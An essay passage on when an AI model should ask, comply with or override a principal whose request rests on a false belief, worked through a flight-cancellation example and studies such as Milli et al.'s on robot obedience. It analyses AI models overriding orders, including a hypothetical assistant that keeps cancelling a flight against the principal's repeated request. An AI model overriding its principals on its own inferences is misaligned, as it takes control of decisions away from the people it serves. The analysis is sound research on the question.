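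Suppose the assistant treats both errors as equally bad and keeps the flight only if p is above 50%. At p = 60% it keeps the flight, with an expected loss of 4. If q = 0.5 and it first asks "Are you sure?", a "yes" lowers p to 43% and it cancels. Asking first therefore raises the expected loss to 30, before counting the loss from asking itself.

Someone who asks can also go wrong by giving the answer too much weight. In an example from *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023), an agent can do nothing, for a payoff of 0, or take a risk that pays 20 in a good state of the world and −30 in a bad one. The agent starts with a 50% probability for the good state and should take the risk only if that probability is above 60%. A bad signal rules out the good state, and a good signal raises its probability to 56%, so an agent that updates correctly does nothing after either signal. An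 agent that overreacts to the good signal and raises the probability to 62.5% takes the risk, and its average payoff falls from 0 to about −1.7.

Whitmeyer notes that an agent that overreacts to a signal can lose any amount if the stakes are high enough, while one that gives the signal too little weight never does worse than with no signal at all. An assistant overreacts if it treats "yes" as strong evidence when many mistaken principals would also say it. An assistant that underestimates q may keep a flight it should cancel, but it would have kept that flight without asking, so its only extra loss comes from asking the question.

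Underestimating q can still leave the assistant worse off than it could have been. If the assistant assumes q is 0.5 when it is really 0.9, it doesn't ask and misses a net gain of 5. If it assumes 0.9 when q is really 0.5, it asks, obeys the answer and ends up 3 worse off than if it had kept the flight without asking.

The freedom to disregard an answer also matters when the assistant can only estimate p as a range, such as 5% to 30%. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that free information can have a negative value for an agent that uses such ranges and has to act on what it learns, but never for one that can ignore the information.

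### Checking the fact instead

The assistant may be able to settle the date without involving the principal. Suppose, as before, that searching the mailbox adds a loss of 0.2 and settles the date half the time. If the search succeeds, the assistant takes the right action and loses nothing further. If it fails, the assistant keeps the flight, with an expected loss of 8. The search therefore reduces the expected loss from 8 to 4, a gain of 4, or 3.8 after subtracting the loss from searching.

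Asking "Are you sure?" also works half the time, yet it is worth nothing at p = 0.2. The assistant can tell when a search has failed, but a mistaken principal who answers "yes" sounds just like one who is right, so the assistant cannot fully trust any confirmation.

The assistant can also combine the two methods. If it searches first and asks the better question only if the search fails, its expected loss is 0.2 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.7, compared with 3 for asking that question straight away.

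A search for the meeting date cannot show whether the principal would want to fly. The figure of p = 0.2 is the product of a 25% chance that the meeting is still on Tuesday and an 80% chance that the principal would then want to fly. If an email confirms Tuesday, the assistant should keep the flight, but there is still a 20% chance that the principal would rather stay at home. Checking the date with certainty is therefore worth 7.5 rather than 8.

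The source also has to be independent of the principal's belief. A note in which the principal wrote "meeting now Thursday" probably records the same belief, which may be mistaken.

### Reducing uncertainty without improving the decision

Some methods choose questions by expected information gain, which is the average amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty. Entropy, expressed in bits, is the usual measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a choice between eight equally likely possibilities has an entropy of three bits.

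Suppose the assistant thinks each of eight colleagues is equally likely to chair the meeting. Asking who will chair it would remove three bits of uncertainty, but the answer makes no difference to the flight. Learning whether the request rests on a mistake would remove only 0.72 bits at p = 0.2, because the assistant already thinks a mistake is fairly unlikely. A method based on information gain would therefore ask about the chair, even though the value of information is 0 for that question and 8 for a perfect answer about the mistake.

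A designer could avoid this by counting only uncertainty about whether there is a mistake, but the measure can still mislead. At p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, "Are you sure?" removes on average 0.27 of the 0.72 bits of that uncertainty, or more than a third. The question still has no value, because neither answer leads the assistant to cancel.

Information gain is a special case of the value of information. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* derives information gain by assuming that the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth. This makes sense for an agent whose only job is to state accurate probabilities. Iqbal and Rainforth argue more generally that anyone who chooses a measure of uncertainty implicitly assumes a certain kind of decision. In the flight example, it is better to state the actual decision and the losses it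 could lead to.

The two methods also differed in practice when the same work on rational clarification tested them on ambiguous factual questions, using a small language model to estimate the quantities involved. With the loosest limits on message length, the method based on information gain asked about nine questions per conversation and scored 0.54 out of 1 for correctness, while the one based on the value of information asked fewer than six and scored 0.55.

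### Questions that help only together

Calculating the value of every possible conversation quickly becomes impractical. A common shortcut is one-step lookahead, in which the assistant values each question as though it would have to act right after the answer. Dong and colleagues' agent uses this method and stops asking when no single question is worth more than the penalty for asking it.

This can make an assistant stop too early. Suppose it can ask two questions about the flight, "Who told you the meeting had moved?" and "Which meeting is on Thursday?" Each reveals half of the mistakes, independently of the other. At p = 0.2, each question by itself is worth 0, so an assistant that looks only one step ahead keeps the flight without asking either.

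The two questions are useful, however, when the assistant asks them in turn. Of the 20 mistakes in 100 requests, the first question reveals ten and the second reveals five more. Five mistakes remain among the 85 principals who confirm twice, or 5.9%, so the assistant can now cancel. Its expected loss is 5 per request before counting the questions. It asks the second question only if the first reveals no mistake, so the questions add 1.9 on average. The total is 6.9, compared with 8 for keeping the flight without asking.

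This works only if the questions fail for different reasons. If the assistant asks "Are you sure?" twice, the ten mistaken principals who said yes the first time will probably say yes again.

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, develop a general theory of how pieces of information combine. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella could look at a barometer or at the clouds. These are substitutes, because each is worth less to someone who has already seen the other. The temperature and the dew point are complements, because neither alone predicts rain well, but rain is much more likely when the two are close together.

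The distinction between substitutes and complements affects how hard it is to choose what to ask. Chen and Waggoner show that, for substitutes with a limited budget, an efficient algorithm can always get at least 63% of the best possible value. For complements, no algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of that value unless the number of calculations grows exponentially with the number of possible questions. This matters most when the list of questions is long. An assistant with five candidate questions has only ten pairs to consider and could check them all.

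### How many questions to ask about preferences

In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) analyse a related problem, in which an assistant has to guess a user's preferences about several features of, say, a holiday plan. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, and each preference has some chance of differing from the group's. In the basic model, a question reveals one preference and carries the same penalty as one wrong guess. The model assumes every answer is true, so it has no bearing on q, but it shows how the best number of questions depends on the other conditions.

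The simplest cases are easy to check by hand. Suppose the groups are equal in size, the plan has ten features, and everyone shares all of their group's tastes. Without asking, the assistant gets five features wrong on average. Asking one question carries a penalty of 1 but reveals the group, which settles all ten features. If individual tastes are completely random, an answer about one feature reveals nothing about the others, and the penalty for asking exceeds the gain. Park and colleagues find that asking two or more questions can be best between these extremes, when the assistant has a fairly good idea of the user's group but is not certain.

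Suppose instead that the groups are unequal, with 90% of users in one group, and that the plan has six features and tastes again match the group exactly. If the assistant never asks, it gets nothing wrong for the majority and all six features wrong for the other 10%. That averages 0.6 errors per user, which is less than the penalty for asking a question, so the best policy on average is never to ask. Park and colleagues point out that such a policy systematically fails users with unusual preferences.

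The same could happen with false beliefs if an assistant used one value of p for every user. Suppose one user in ten mixes up dates in 5% of their flight cancellations and the others never do. The average p is 0.5%, below the 1% threshold, so the assistant would never ask. It should ask the users who mix up dates, and it could if it estimated p for each person.

Park and colleagues also measure success in ways that give extra weight to the users who do worst. As this aversion to inequality increases, the best number of questions can rise and then fall. In one example with 25 features, it goes from four to six and then down to two.

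They then tried the approach on 5,000 people's real rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The program had to predict which two each person liked best, and each question counted as 0.3 of a wrong guess. The average result did not improve until the third question and was best after four, so an assistant that used the same question order but looked only one question ahead would have asked nothing. With a stronger aversion to inequality, the best number of questions rose to nine and then to all ten. It did not fall again as it had in the model, because the penalty per question was small enough that every user still benefited after answering all ten.

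## Estimating the probability that a request rests on a false belief

An assistant needs an estimate of p to apply the thresholds. It can calculate one with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, from three simpler quantities: how often people in the principal's position are wrong, how likely the evidence would be if this principal were wrong, and how likely it would be if they were right.

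Suppose that 3% of people who write that a meeting has moved are wrong about it. If the principal is wrong, the calendar lists the meeting on Tuesday with probability 0.8, since some meetings never reach the calendar. If the principal is right, the calendar still lists Tuesday with probability 0.1, because nobody has updated the entry. Given the Tuesday entry, the probability that the principal is wrong is

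(0.03 × 0.8) / (0.03 × 0.8 + 0.97 × 0.1) = 0.024 / 0.121 ≈ 0.20.

In a thousand such requests, 30 principals are wrong, and the calendar contradicts 24 of them. The other 970 are right, but the calendar contradicts 97 of them. A Tuesday entry is eight times as likely if the principal is wrong, but mistakes are so rare that the principal is still probably right.

As before, p excludes principals who would cancel even if they knew the facts. If the chance of that is 30% regardless of what the calendar lists, p is 0.7 × 0.20, or about 0.14. This is lower than the 0.2 used earlier, but the assistant should still ask, or keep the flight if it can't reach the principal. The 30% is probably too high for someone who gives the meeting as their reason for cancelling.

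### When the assistant's information is out of date

In 97 of the 121 conflicts, the principal is right and the calendar is out of date. An assistant that always trusted the calendar would wrongly correct the principal in about four out of five conflicts.

How much weight the calendar should get depends mostly on how often it still shows the old date after a meeting moves. The table varies that figure and holds the others fixed.

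| Chance that the calendar keeps the old date | Chance that the principal is wrong | p |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (updates automatically) | 71% | 50% |
| 10% (flight example) | 20% | 14% |
| 40% (people update it by hand) | 6% | 4% |

In the last row, p is below the 9.1% threshold, so an assistant that cannot reach the principal should cancel the flight.

The assistant also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If it created the calendar entry from an old email, the entry and the email are one piece of evidence. Treating them as two independent sources would raise its estimate of the chance that the principal is wrong from 20% to 66%.

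Language models make a related error when they check facts. Wang and colleagues asked models whether single assumptions taken from questions were true. On questions built from a database of facts, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 93.7% of the false assumptions but accepted only 76.3% of the true ones. A rejection is about four times as likely for a false assumption as for a true one, which makes it weaker evidence than the calendar entry. With a 3% prior, a rejection raises the probability of a mistake to only 11%. An acceptance is more useful because it lowers the probability to about 0.3%, well below the threshold below which the assistant should comply without asking.

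On questions about cancer, the same model with web search accepted only 31% of true assumptions, so a rejection there was almost no evidence that an assumption was false. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to checkers that reject whatever they cannot prove. A request may also contain several assumptions. The flight request has four: the meeting has moved, the new day is Thursday, there is a Tuesday flight, and the flight was for the meeting. If a checker wrongly rejected each true assumption 24% of the time, independently, it would object to about two-thirds of requests whose four assumptions were all true.

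### Finding a prior

The 3% prior is invented, and real priors vary widely between tasks. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had software engineers read 100 conversations between programmers and coding agents. The engineers judged that 23 began with an instruction containing a material error. Wang and colleagues found false assumptions in about 13% of the chatbot questions they sampled.

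Neither figure can be used directly as an estimate of p. Ruan and colleagues sampled only conversations of more than eight turns, where problems are probably more common than usual. An incorrect instruction may also reflect a preference or a poor choice of method rather than a false belief. Of the 47 instructions that were incorrect, incomplete or both, the engineers attributed 25 to the user's limited view of the project and 17 to preferences, experience or expertise.

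A travel assistant's best source for the prior is probably its own history of cancellations, including how often this principal has mixed up dates before. Changing the prior from 3% to 1% would lower the probability that the principal is wrong from 20% to 7%, so a rough prior can affect the estimate as much as the quality of the calendar does.

### Explaining a request by a goal and a belief

A request depends on two things the assistant cannot see, what the person wants and what they think is true. Different pairs can explain the same request equally well. Suppose the assistant has confirmed that the meeting is on Tuesday, and the principal writes only "Cancel my Tuesday flight", without a reason. Before the message arrived, the assistant saw a 5% chance that the principal wanted to skip the meeting and, independently, a 5% chance that they believed it had moved to Thursday. Assume that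 anyone who wants to attend and knows the date never cancels, and that the other three types are equally likely to. The probabilities after the message are:

| | Believes it is on Tuesday | Believes it is on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to attend | 0% | 48.7% |
| Wants to skip it | 48.7% | 2.6% |

The two leading explanations are equally probable but call for opposite actions. A principal who wants to attend but has the wrong day needs the seat, while one who knows the day and wants to skip the meeting should get the cancellation. The probability p is the total probability of the pairs in which the principal would withdraw the request on learning the facts, here 48.7%. It excludes the bottom right cell, where the principal has a false belief but would cancel anyway.

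If the principal repeats "cancel it" more firmly, both explanations fit as well as before. Evidence helps only if it is more likely under one pair than under the other. Suppose the principal also asks for a Wednesday evening flight to the same city. If someone who wants to attend on Thursday would do this 50% of the time, and someone who wants to skip the meeting 2% of the time, p rises to 96%, and the assistant should keep the Tuesday flight without asking. A note to the organiser apologising for Tuesday would be strong evidence for the other pair. The original message, "the meeting has moved to Thursday", also helps distinguish the pairs, because someone who wanted to skip the meeting would have little reason to write it.

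What the principal has seen is useful evidence too. If the organiser moved the meeting to Thursday and then back to Tuesday, and the principal opened only the first email, the principal is much more likely to believe wrongly that the meeting is on Thursday. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs*, built this idea into a system that tracks people through several cameras. If someone puts down a cup and leaves, and another person then moves it, the system infers that the first person still believes the cup is where they left it.

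### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, gave an early general method for inferring preferences and beliefs together. They describe a person by a set of properties θ, which includes what the person values, what they believe, how strongly they favour immediate rewards and how erratic their choices are. Bayes' rule then gives

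P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) · P(θ),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". To find how likely an action is, they assume that people are noisily rational, choosing each action with a probability proportional to exp(α × its expected utility), given what the person believes. A higher α means fewer errors.

In the flight example, a principal who wants to attend and believes the meeting is on Tuesday expects to lose 100 by cancelling. One who believes it is on Thursday expects to lose, say, 10 by keeping a useless ticket. With α = 0.05, the first cancels with probability 0.7% and the second with probability 62%, so a cancellation is strong evidence that the principal falsely believes the meeting is on Thursday. With α = 0.01, the probabilities are 27% and 52%, so the cancellation could easily be a slip. The inference therefore depends on an assumption about how careful people are, and a single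 request is not enough to test it.

Evans and colleagues applied the method to a person walking through a small grid of restaurants. In one case, the person takes a long route to a vegetarian café and passes a closed noodle shop on the way. They may have wanted noodles without knowing that the shop was closed, or they may have taken the long route to avoid the temptation of a doughnut shop. The method gives each explanation a probability. In a test, 71 people wrote explanations of this path or another one. For both paths, the three most common types of explanation matched the three that the method rated most probable.

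In another test, a person chose doughnuts twice and the café once, but one of the choices suggested an effort to avoid temptation. The method gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. These comparisons show that the method's inferences are somewhat like people's, but not whether they are correct, because the walkers were fictional and had no real beliefs to check.

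Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer a person's mistaken beliefs about how a system behaves. They watch the person perform tasks with known goals and search for the rules under which the person's actions would have made sense. On a new task with an unknown goal, their program uses those rules to work out what the person expects each action to do, then takes whatever action actually produces that result.

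Twelve people tried this in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. Players fired the engines as though gravity were weaker than it was, and the program inferred that they expected a slower game. With its help, they landed successfully significantly more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, even though the program was replacing some of the actions they had chosen. The program was overriding them in the sense used for the flight, departing from the command to achieve what the person meant by it.

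The method has the same ambiguity as the flight request. With only one task, any sequence of actions is consistent with the player believing that every button led straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues suggest either observing several tasks with different known goals or assuming that the person's beliefs are close to the truth. In a simulation, learning goals and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. They connect this to theoretical work by Armstrong and Mindermann on why behaviour alone cannot reveal both a person's preferences and their rationality.

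An assistant could apply the first remedy by learning from past trips where it knows what the principal wanted. If this principal has often confused two weekly meetings, the assistant should be more suspicious of a new request that fits the same confusion.

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2021) had teams of three search a virtual building for victims and leave numbered markers at the doors. They planted a false belief by giving one member of each team a key in which the meanings of two markers were swapped. They tested whether a program could infer who held the wrong key from what the players saw and which markers they placed.

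It was right in 65% of cases in tests on 52 missions, where guessing would give 33%. On another 12 missions it was right in 41% of cases, and human observers did no better than chance. Many errors occurred because players hardly used the markers or made up their own uses for them, such as flagging rubble. In the flight example, the principal might similarly cancel for a reason the assistant never considered. If the true explanation is missing from the list, Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the wrong explanations.

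### Adding what people say

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) extends this kind of inference to spoken instructions. Its program, CLIPS, assumes the person has a plan for both partners and mentions a few important steps of it. The program computes a plan for each possible goal, and a language model estimates how likely a person describing that plan would be to say what this person said. The program combines these estimates with evidence from the person's actions, then chooses the help with the lowest expected cost.

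In one kind of puzzle, a player who needs keys to reach a gem asks, "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys. Across 30 puzzles, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for human judges and 0.29 for GPT-4V, a language model of the time that could read images. The average for CLIPS fell to 0.55 with the instruction alone and 0.31 with the actions alone, so each source supplied information that the other lacked. If a player asked for one key but needed two, CLIPS fetched both.

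CLIPS can fill gaps in an instruction, but it assumes that the principal knows the goal, the costs and the state of the world. Like the original assistance game, it would therefore treat the mistaken flight request as a change in what the principal wants. Representing a mistake would require a separate variable for the principal's belief about the date. CLIPS also cannot ask questions, and its rule for choosing an action, like Fern's, assumes that all doubt about the goal will soon disappear.

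Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that if the assistant treats its own behaviour as evidence of what the person wants, it may wrongly conclude from its inaction so far that the person needs no help. CLIPS therefore updates only on what the person does and says.

### Using language models to infer beliefs

The older methods required researchers to list the possible goals and beliefs by hand, which is impractical for an assistant that may receive almost any request. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) had a language model read a description of a situation and write code for the possible goals, beliefs and actions. A separate program then applied Bayes' rule.

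They tested the combined system on several sets of scenes, including 78 in which a student looks for a food truck but can't see all of them. It matched human judgments about the characters' goals and beliefs more closely than the same language model did alone. It also did significantly better than a version in which the language model wrote the same code but estimated the probabilities itself. In Derner's robot experiments, separate code also did better than a prompted model at making the final decision.

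Other systems leave more of the inference to the language model. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a model predicts what a person would do under each possible goal, compares the predictions with what the person did, and gives each goal a probability. An assistant could do the same with pairs of goals and beliefs, estimating how likely someone who wants to attend and has the wrong day would be to send this message. *UserHarness* (2026) describes a ledger of what a user has observed. If the user did not see a change, the ledger keeps their old belief. In the flight example, it would record which of the organiser's emails the principal had opened.

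Ruan and colleagues measured how well current models identify the belief behind a mistaken request. In one of their examples, a programmer sees an error about a missing package and asks the agent to reinstall it, when the package is already installed in a different Python environment. They write the inference as

P(b | o, g, τ) ∝ P(τ | o, g, b) · P(b | o, g),

where b is a possible belief, o is what the user has seen, g is the request and τ is the conversation so far. The formula describes the task, and the models do not have to calculate it. Another model scored their descriptions of the user's belief against a checklist.

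Across four subject areas, the average belief score of GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 55 out of 100 with no earlier conversation to 69 with ten earlier turns. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 52 to 68 and Gemini 3.8 Flash from 58 to 66. A wrong inference could do harm. When Ruan and colleagues gave models descriptions of users from other cases, the models' solutions were worse on average.

All 390 test cases contained a mistake, so the scores don't measure how often a model would wrongly find a false belief behind a sound request. An assistant needs both this false-alarm rate and the rate of missed mistakes to calculate p. Missed mistakes remain common in some settings. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) found that reasoning models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false assumptions in questions.

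### Calibration

Whatever method produces p, the thresholds work as intended only if the estimates are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the requests given a p of 20% do rest on mistakes. If the assistant puts p at 95% when it should be 70%, it keeps the flight without asking. The expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3, compared with 1 for asking and getting a reliable answer. The opposite error, estimating 0.5% when p should be 5%, has an expected loss of 5, as shown earlier.

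The first error is harmless if the question fails to reveal one mistake in ten. The threshold for overriding without asking is then 45%, and both 70% and 95% are above it.

Two common scores measure how far stated probabilities are from the truth, and lower is better for both. Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. The Brier score is the average of (c − z)², where c is the stated probability and z is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

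A good average Brier score can hide the errors that matter most here. Stating a probability of c when the true probability is t raises the expected score by (c − t)². Stating 95% instead of 70% therefore adds 0.0625, while stating 0.5% instead of 5% adds only about 0.002. Yet the second error is worse for the principal with the flight, raising the expected loss by 4, compared with 2 for the first.

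Calibration is not enough to make an estimate useful either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model can have zero calibration error by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. Suppose 20 of 100 requests rest on mistakes. An assistant that sets p at 20% for every request is calibrated, but it asks 100 questions. An assistant that can identify 50 sound requests, and sets p at 0 for those and 40% for the rest, is also calibrated but needs to ask only 50.

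ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state a probability that each answer was correct. Some questions were unanswerable without special knowledge, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing among the four options and stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875.

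| | Correct answers | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four types of question, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on some. Newer models are now available, but even the best calibration error in the test, about 7 percentage points, is large compared with a threshold of 1%.

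Models can be much more overconfident when a task is too hard for them. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports on models that answered 16% to 29% of a difficult ten-option test correctly. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by the probabilities they assigned internally to their answers.

A model's internal signals may provide better estimates. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an internal signal that tracks accuracy well but is almost unrelated to the confidence the model states. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the signal reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which companies often withhold.

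All these studies measure a model's confidence in its own answers. A model could be well calibrated about its answers and still misjudge how often people confuse their meetings, so developers should compare an assistant's past estimates of p with how often the requests turned out to be mistaken. Checking low probabilities takes a lot of data. Even if none of 300 requests with an estimate below 1% turned out to be mistaken, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%.

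User corrections, the objections that principals raise after the assistant has acted, miss some mistakes because people don't always notice or report them. The assistant could instead ask about a random sample of the requests it would otherwise carry out. In the flight example, the loss from 300 such questions would equal the loss from three wrong cancellations, and the questions would still miss any mistake that the principal repeated in the answer.

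## Obeying or overriding a fallible person

An assistant that infers what its principal wants can act on that inference instead of the literal request. The idea goes back at least to the "Do What I Mean" software of 1970, which corrected programmers' errors by guessing what they had intended. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) worked out when such guessing helps a person who sometimes gives the wrong order, and when it does harm. In one of their examples, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

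### The model

In each round, a person orders a robot to take one of several actions, and the robot either follows the order or does something else. Both receive the same reward, as in an assistance game. Every action has measurable features, such as the price and arrival time of a flight, and the reward for action a is a weighted sum:

R(a) = θ₁φ₁(a) + θ₂φ₂(a) + …

Here φ₁(a) is the amount of the first feature that action a has, and θ₁ is how much the person cares about that feature. The person knows these weights, but the robot can only estimate them from the orders so far. Milli and colleagues mostly analyse a simple version in which the robot's action in one round does not affect the next.

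The person is noisily rational, as in the previous section, but the formula divides the reward by a noise parameter β instead of multiplying it by α, so a higher β means more errors. If one action is worth 2 more than another, the person orders it about 2.7 times as often when β = 2, but only 1.2 times as often when β = 10.

Milli and colleagues define two measures. Obedience is the probability that the robot follows the latest order. The autonomy advantage is the expected extra reward from the robot's action compared with following the order:

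Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)].

In the flight example at p = 0.2, keeping the flight lowers the expected loss from 20 to 8, an autonomy advantage of 12. At p = 0.005, the assistant should cancel as ordered, and the advantage is 0. A robot that follows every order always has an advantage of 0, so a robot can have a positive advantage only if it sometimes disobeys.

### Why disobedience pays if the model is right

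The best robot works out the average value of each weight, given all the orders so far, and picks the action with the highest reward under those averages. The averages are enough because the reward is a weighted sum. On average, this robot does at least as well as one that always obeys, because it can still follow an order when that is the best choice. A particular override may still turn out badly.

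The best robot is blindly obedient only if the person always gives the best order. If the person never errs, the robot can rule out any weights that would make an order it has received wrong. The latest order is then the best action under all the remaining weights, so the robot follows it. If the person sometimes errs, the robot's estimates approach the true weights as orders accumulate, provided it did not rule those weights out at the start. It then recognises some orders as errors and does something better.

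In the long run, the robot follows an order only if the ordered action is best. If 70% of the person's orders are right, the robot ends up obeying 70% of them. The autonomy advantage settles at the average loss the person's errors would have caused, so it is larger when the orders are worse. But an error-prone person's orders reveal less about what the person wants, so the robot takes longer to learn.

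Milli and colleagues simulated this with 10 actions, 10 features and β = 2, drawing the weights and features at random. Over 100 orders, the robot's advantage rose towards the maximum, while its obedience fell towards the share of orders that were right. In further runs, they varied β from 1 to 10 and continued for up to 500 orders. With a noisier person, the robot's advantage was eventually higher but grew more slowly, so early on it can be smaller with an erratic person than with a careful one.

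A principal counts as "rational" here only if the order is in fact the best one, so someone who reasons perfectly from the wrong meeting date is not rational. The guarantee that the best robot does no worse than an obedient one also covers such mistakes, but only if the robot correctly models how they arise.

### The benefit of the doubt

Averaging over all possible weights takes a lot of computation, so designers often use a shortcut called maximum-likelihood estimation. The robot picks the single set of weights that makes the person's orders most probable, then acts as though those weights were correct.

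After one order, the best-fitting weights make that order the best action. Making those weights larger always makes the order more probable, so the designer has to cap their size to keep the estimate from growing without limit. With a high enough cap, the maximum-likelihood robot follows the first order whenever any set of weights would make that order the best action. The robot that averages over weights may disobey the first order, because its prior can outweigh the evidence from one order. Milli and colleagues prove that if any robot that infers preferences in this framework follows the first order, the maximum-likelihood robot does too.

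This can be a disadvantage when the principal is mistaken. If told to cancel the flight, the maximum-likelihood robot would infer that the principal wants to skip the meeting and would cancel. It uses no prior information about how rarely people want to skip meetings. It also does not consider that a wrong cancellation is ten times as bad as a wrong refusal, because it treats its estimate as certain.

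Another advantage of the shortcut, however, is that assuming the wrong β doesn't change how the robot ranks actions, because its estimated weights all grow or shrink in proportion. A wrong β does affect the averaging robot, which gives the orders too much weight compared with its prior if it assumes too little noise, and too little weight if it assumes too much.

### When the robot leaves something out

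An assistant that doesn't know everything a person cares about will mistake some sensible orders for errors. Suppose three flights cost 100, 200 and 300, and the person orders the middle one because it arrives just before their meeting. An assistant that knows only about prices can explain a preference for the cheapest flight or, less plausibly, the most expensive. No weight on price makes the middle flight the best choice, so the assistant will never book it, however often the person asks.

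Milli and colleagues tested this by giving a maximum-likelihood robot between 1 and 20 features, while the person cared about 10. With features missing, the robot was less obedient than it should have been, and its autonomy advantage could be negative, meaning blind obedience would have been better. With superfluous features, it was more obedient than with the right ones, since it had more ways to make sense of an order. It still did better than a blindly obedient robot, and in time it learned to ignore the irrelevant features. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

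They also propose a trial period to detect whether the robot's model is missing features. The robot always obeys the first ten orders, but for each one it works out whether it would have followed that order if it had been the first. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should find that it would have followed nearly all of them, unless people often give orders that could not be best under any weights. If it would have disobeyed too many, its model is probably wrong, and it obeys every order from then on. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and just as well when they were not.

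### One false belief and many orders

The model treats errors as independent. A person who gives a wrong order in one round is no more likely to make the same error in the next, so the errors tend to cancel out over many orders. A false belief, however, produces the same error every time until something corrects it.

Suppose the principal has plane tickets for a series of Tuesday meetings and misreads an email as moving the whole series to Thursday. Before any of the meetings takes place, they ask the assistant to cancel the first flight, then the second, then the third, each just before its cancellation deadline and without giving a reason. The assistant knows the meetings are on Tuesdays and assumes the principal knows this too. At the start, it thinks there is a 95% chance the principal wants to attend the series and a 5% chance they want to skip it.

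With α = 0.05, as in the previous section, a principal who knows the date and wants to attend the meetings cancels a flight by accident 0.7% of the time. One who wants to skip them cancels 62% of the time. Each cancellation is therefore 93 times as likely if the principal wants to skip. The table shows p after each request for this assistant and for one that allows a 5% chance that the principal has the wrong day.

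| Cancellation requests so far | p if the assistant ignores false beliefs | p if it allows for them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 53% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 49% |
| 3 | 0.002% | 49% |

Suppose the assistants can only obey or override, like Milli and colleagues' robot. The assistant that ignores false beliefs keeps the first flight, because 17% is above the 9.1% threshold. After the second request, it concludes that the principal wants to skip the meetings, so it cancels the second and third flights. The principal loses 200, compared with 300 if a blindly obedient assistant had cancelled all three.

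So far the assistant has done better than blind obedience, but it has also learned a false preference. Suppose the principal now discovers the mistake and asks the assistant to keep the fourth flight. According to the assistant's model, someone who wants to skip the meetings would accidentally ask to keep a ticket 38% of the time, so it treats the request as an accident and cancels the flight. If the principal kept asking, the assistant would override eight of these requests and obey the ninth, raising the total loss to 1,000. No sensible designer would allow this, but it follows correctly from a model that assumes the principal has fixed preferences and no false beliefs.

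The assistant that allows for false beliefs never becomes so confident, because a mistake about the date would explain the repeated cancellations as well as a wish to skip the meetings would. It therefore keeps all three flights. If it can ask, one question that mentions the calendar will probably show which explanation is right.

Assuming that the principal is more careless only delays the false conclusion. With α = 0.01, p falls below 1%, the threshold for complying without asking, after 12 cancellations instead of two. The maximum-likelihood robot can tolerate a wrong β, but that does not help here, because the model assumes the wrong kind of error by the principal rather than the wrong amount.

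The assistant could instead treat only the suspicious requests as unreliable. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does something similar with the human feedback used to train language models, adjusting the assumed rationality for each response rather than setting it once for everyone. But an assistant that gave the three cancellations no weight would remain 95% sure that the principal wanted to attend. That is above the 90% threshold for overriding without asking, so the assistant would also keep the flights of a principal who really wanted to skip.

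### More data does not solve the problem

Evans and colleagues find the same problem with repeated errors. They give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program that treats the smoking as a series of random slips may predict it well but still get the person's values wrong.

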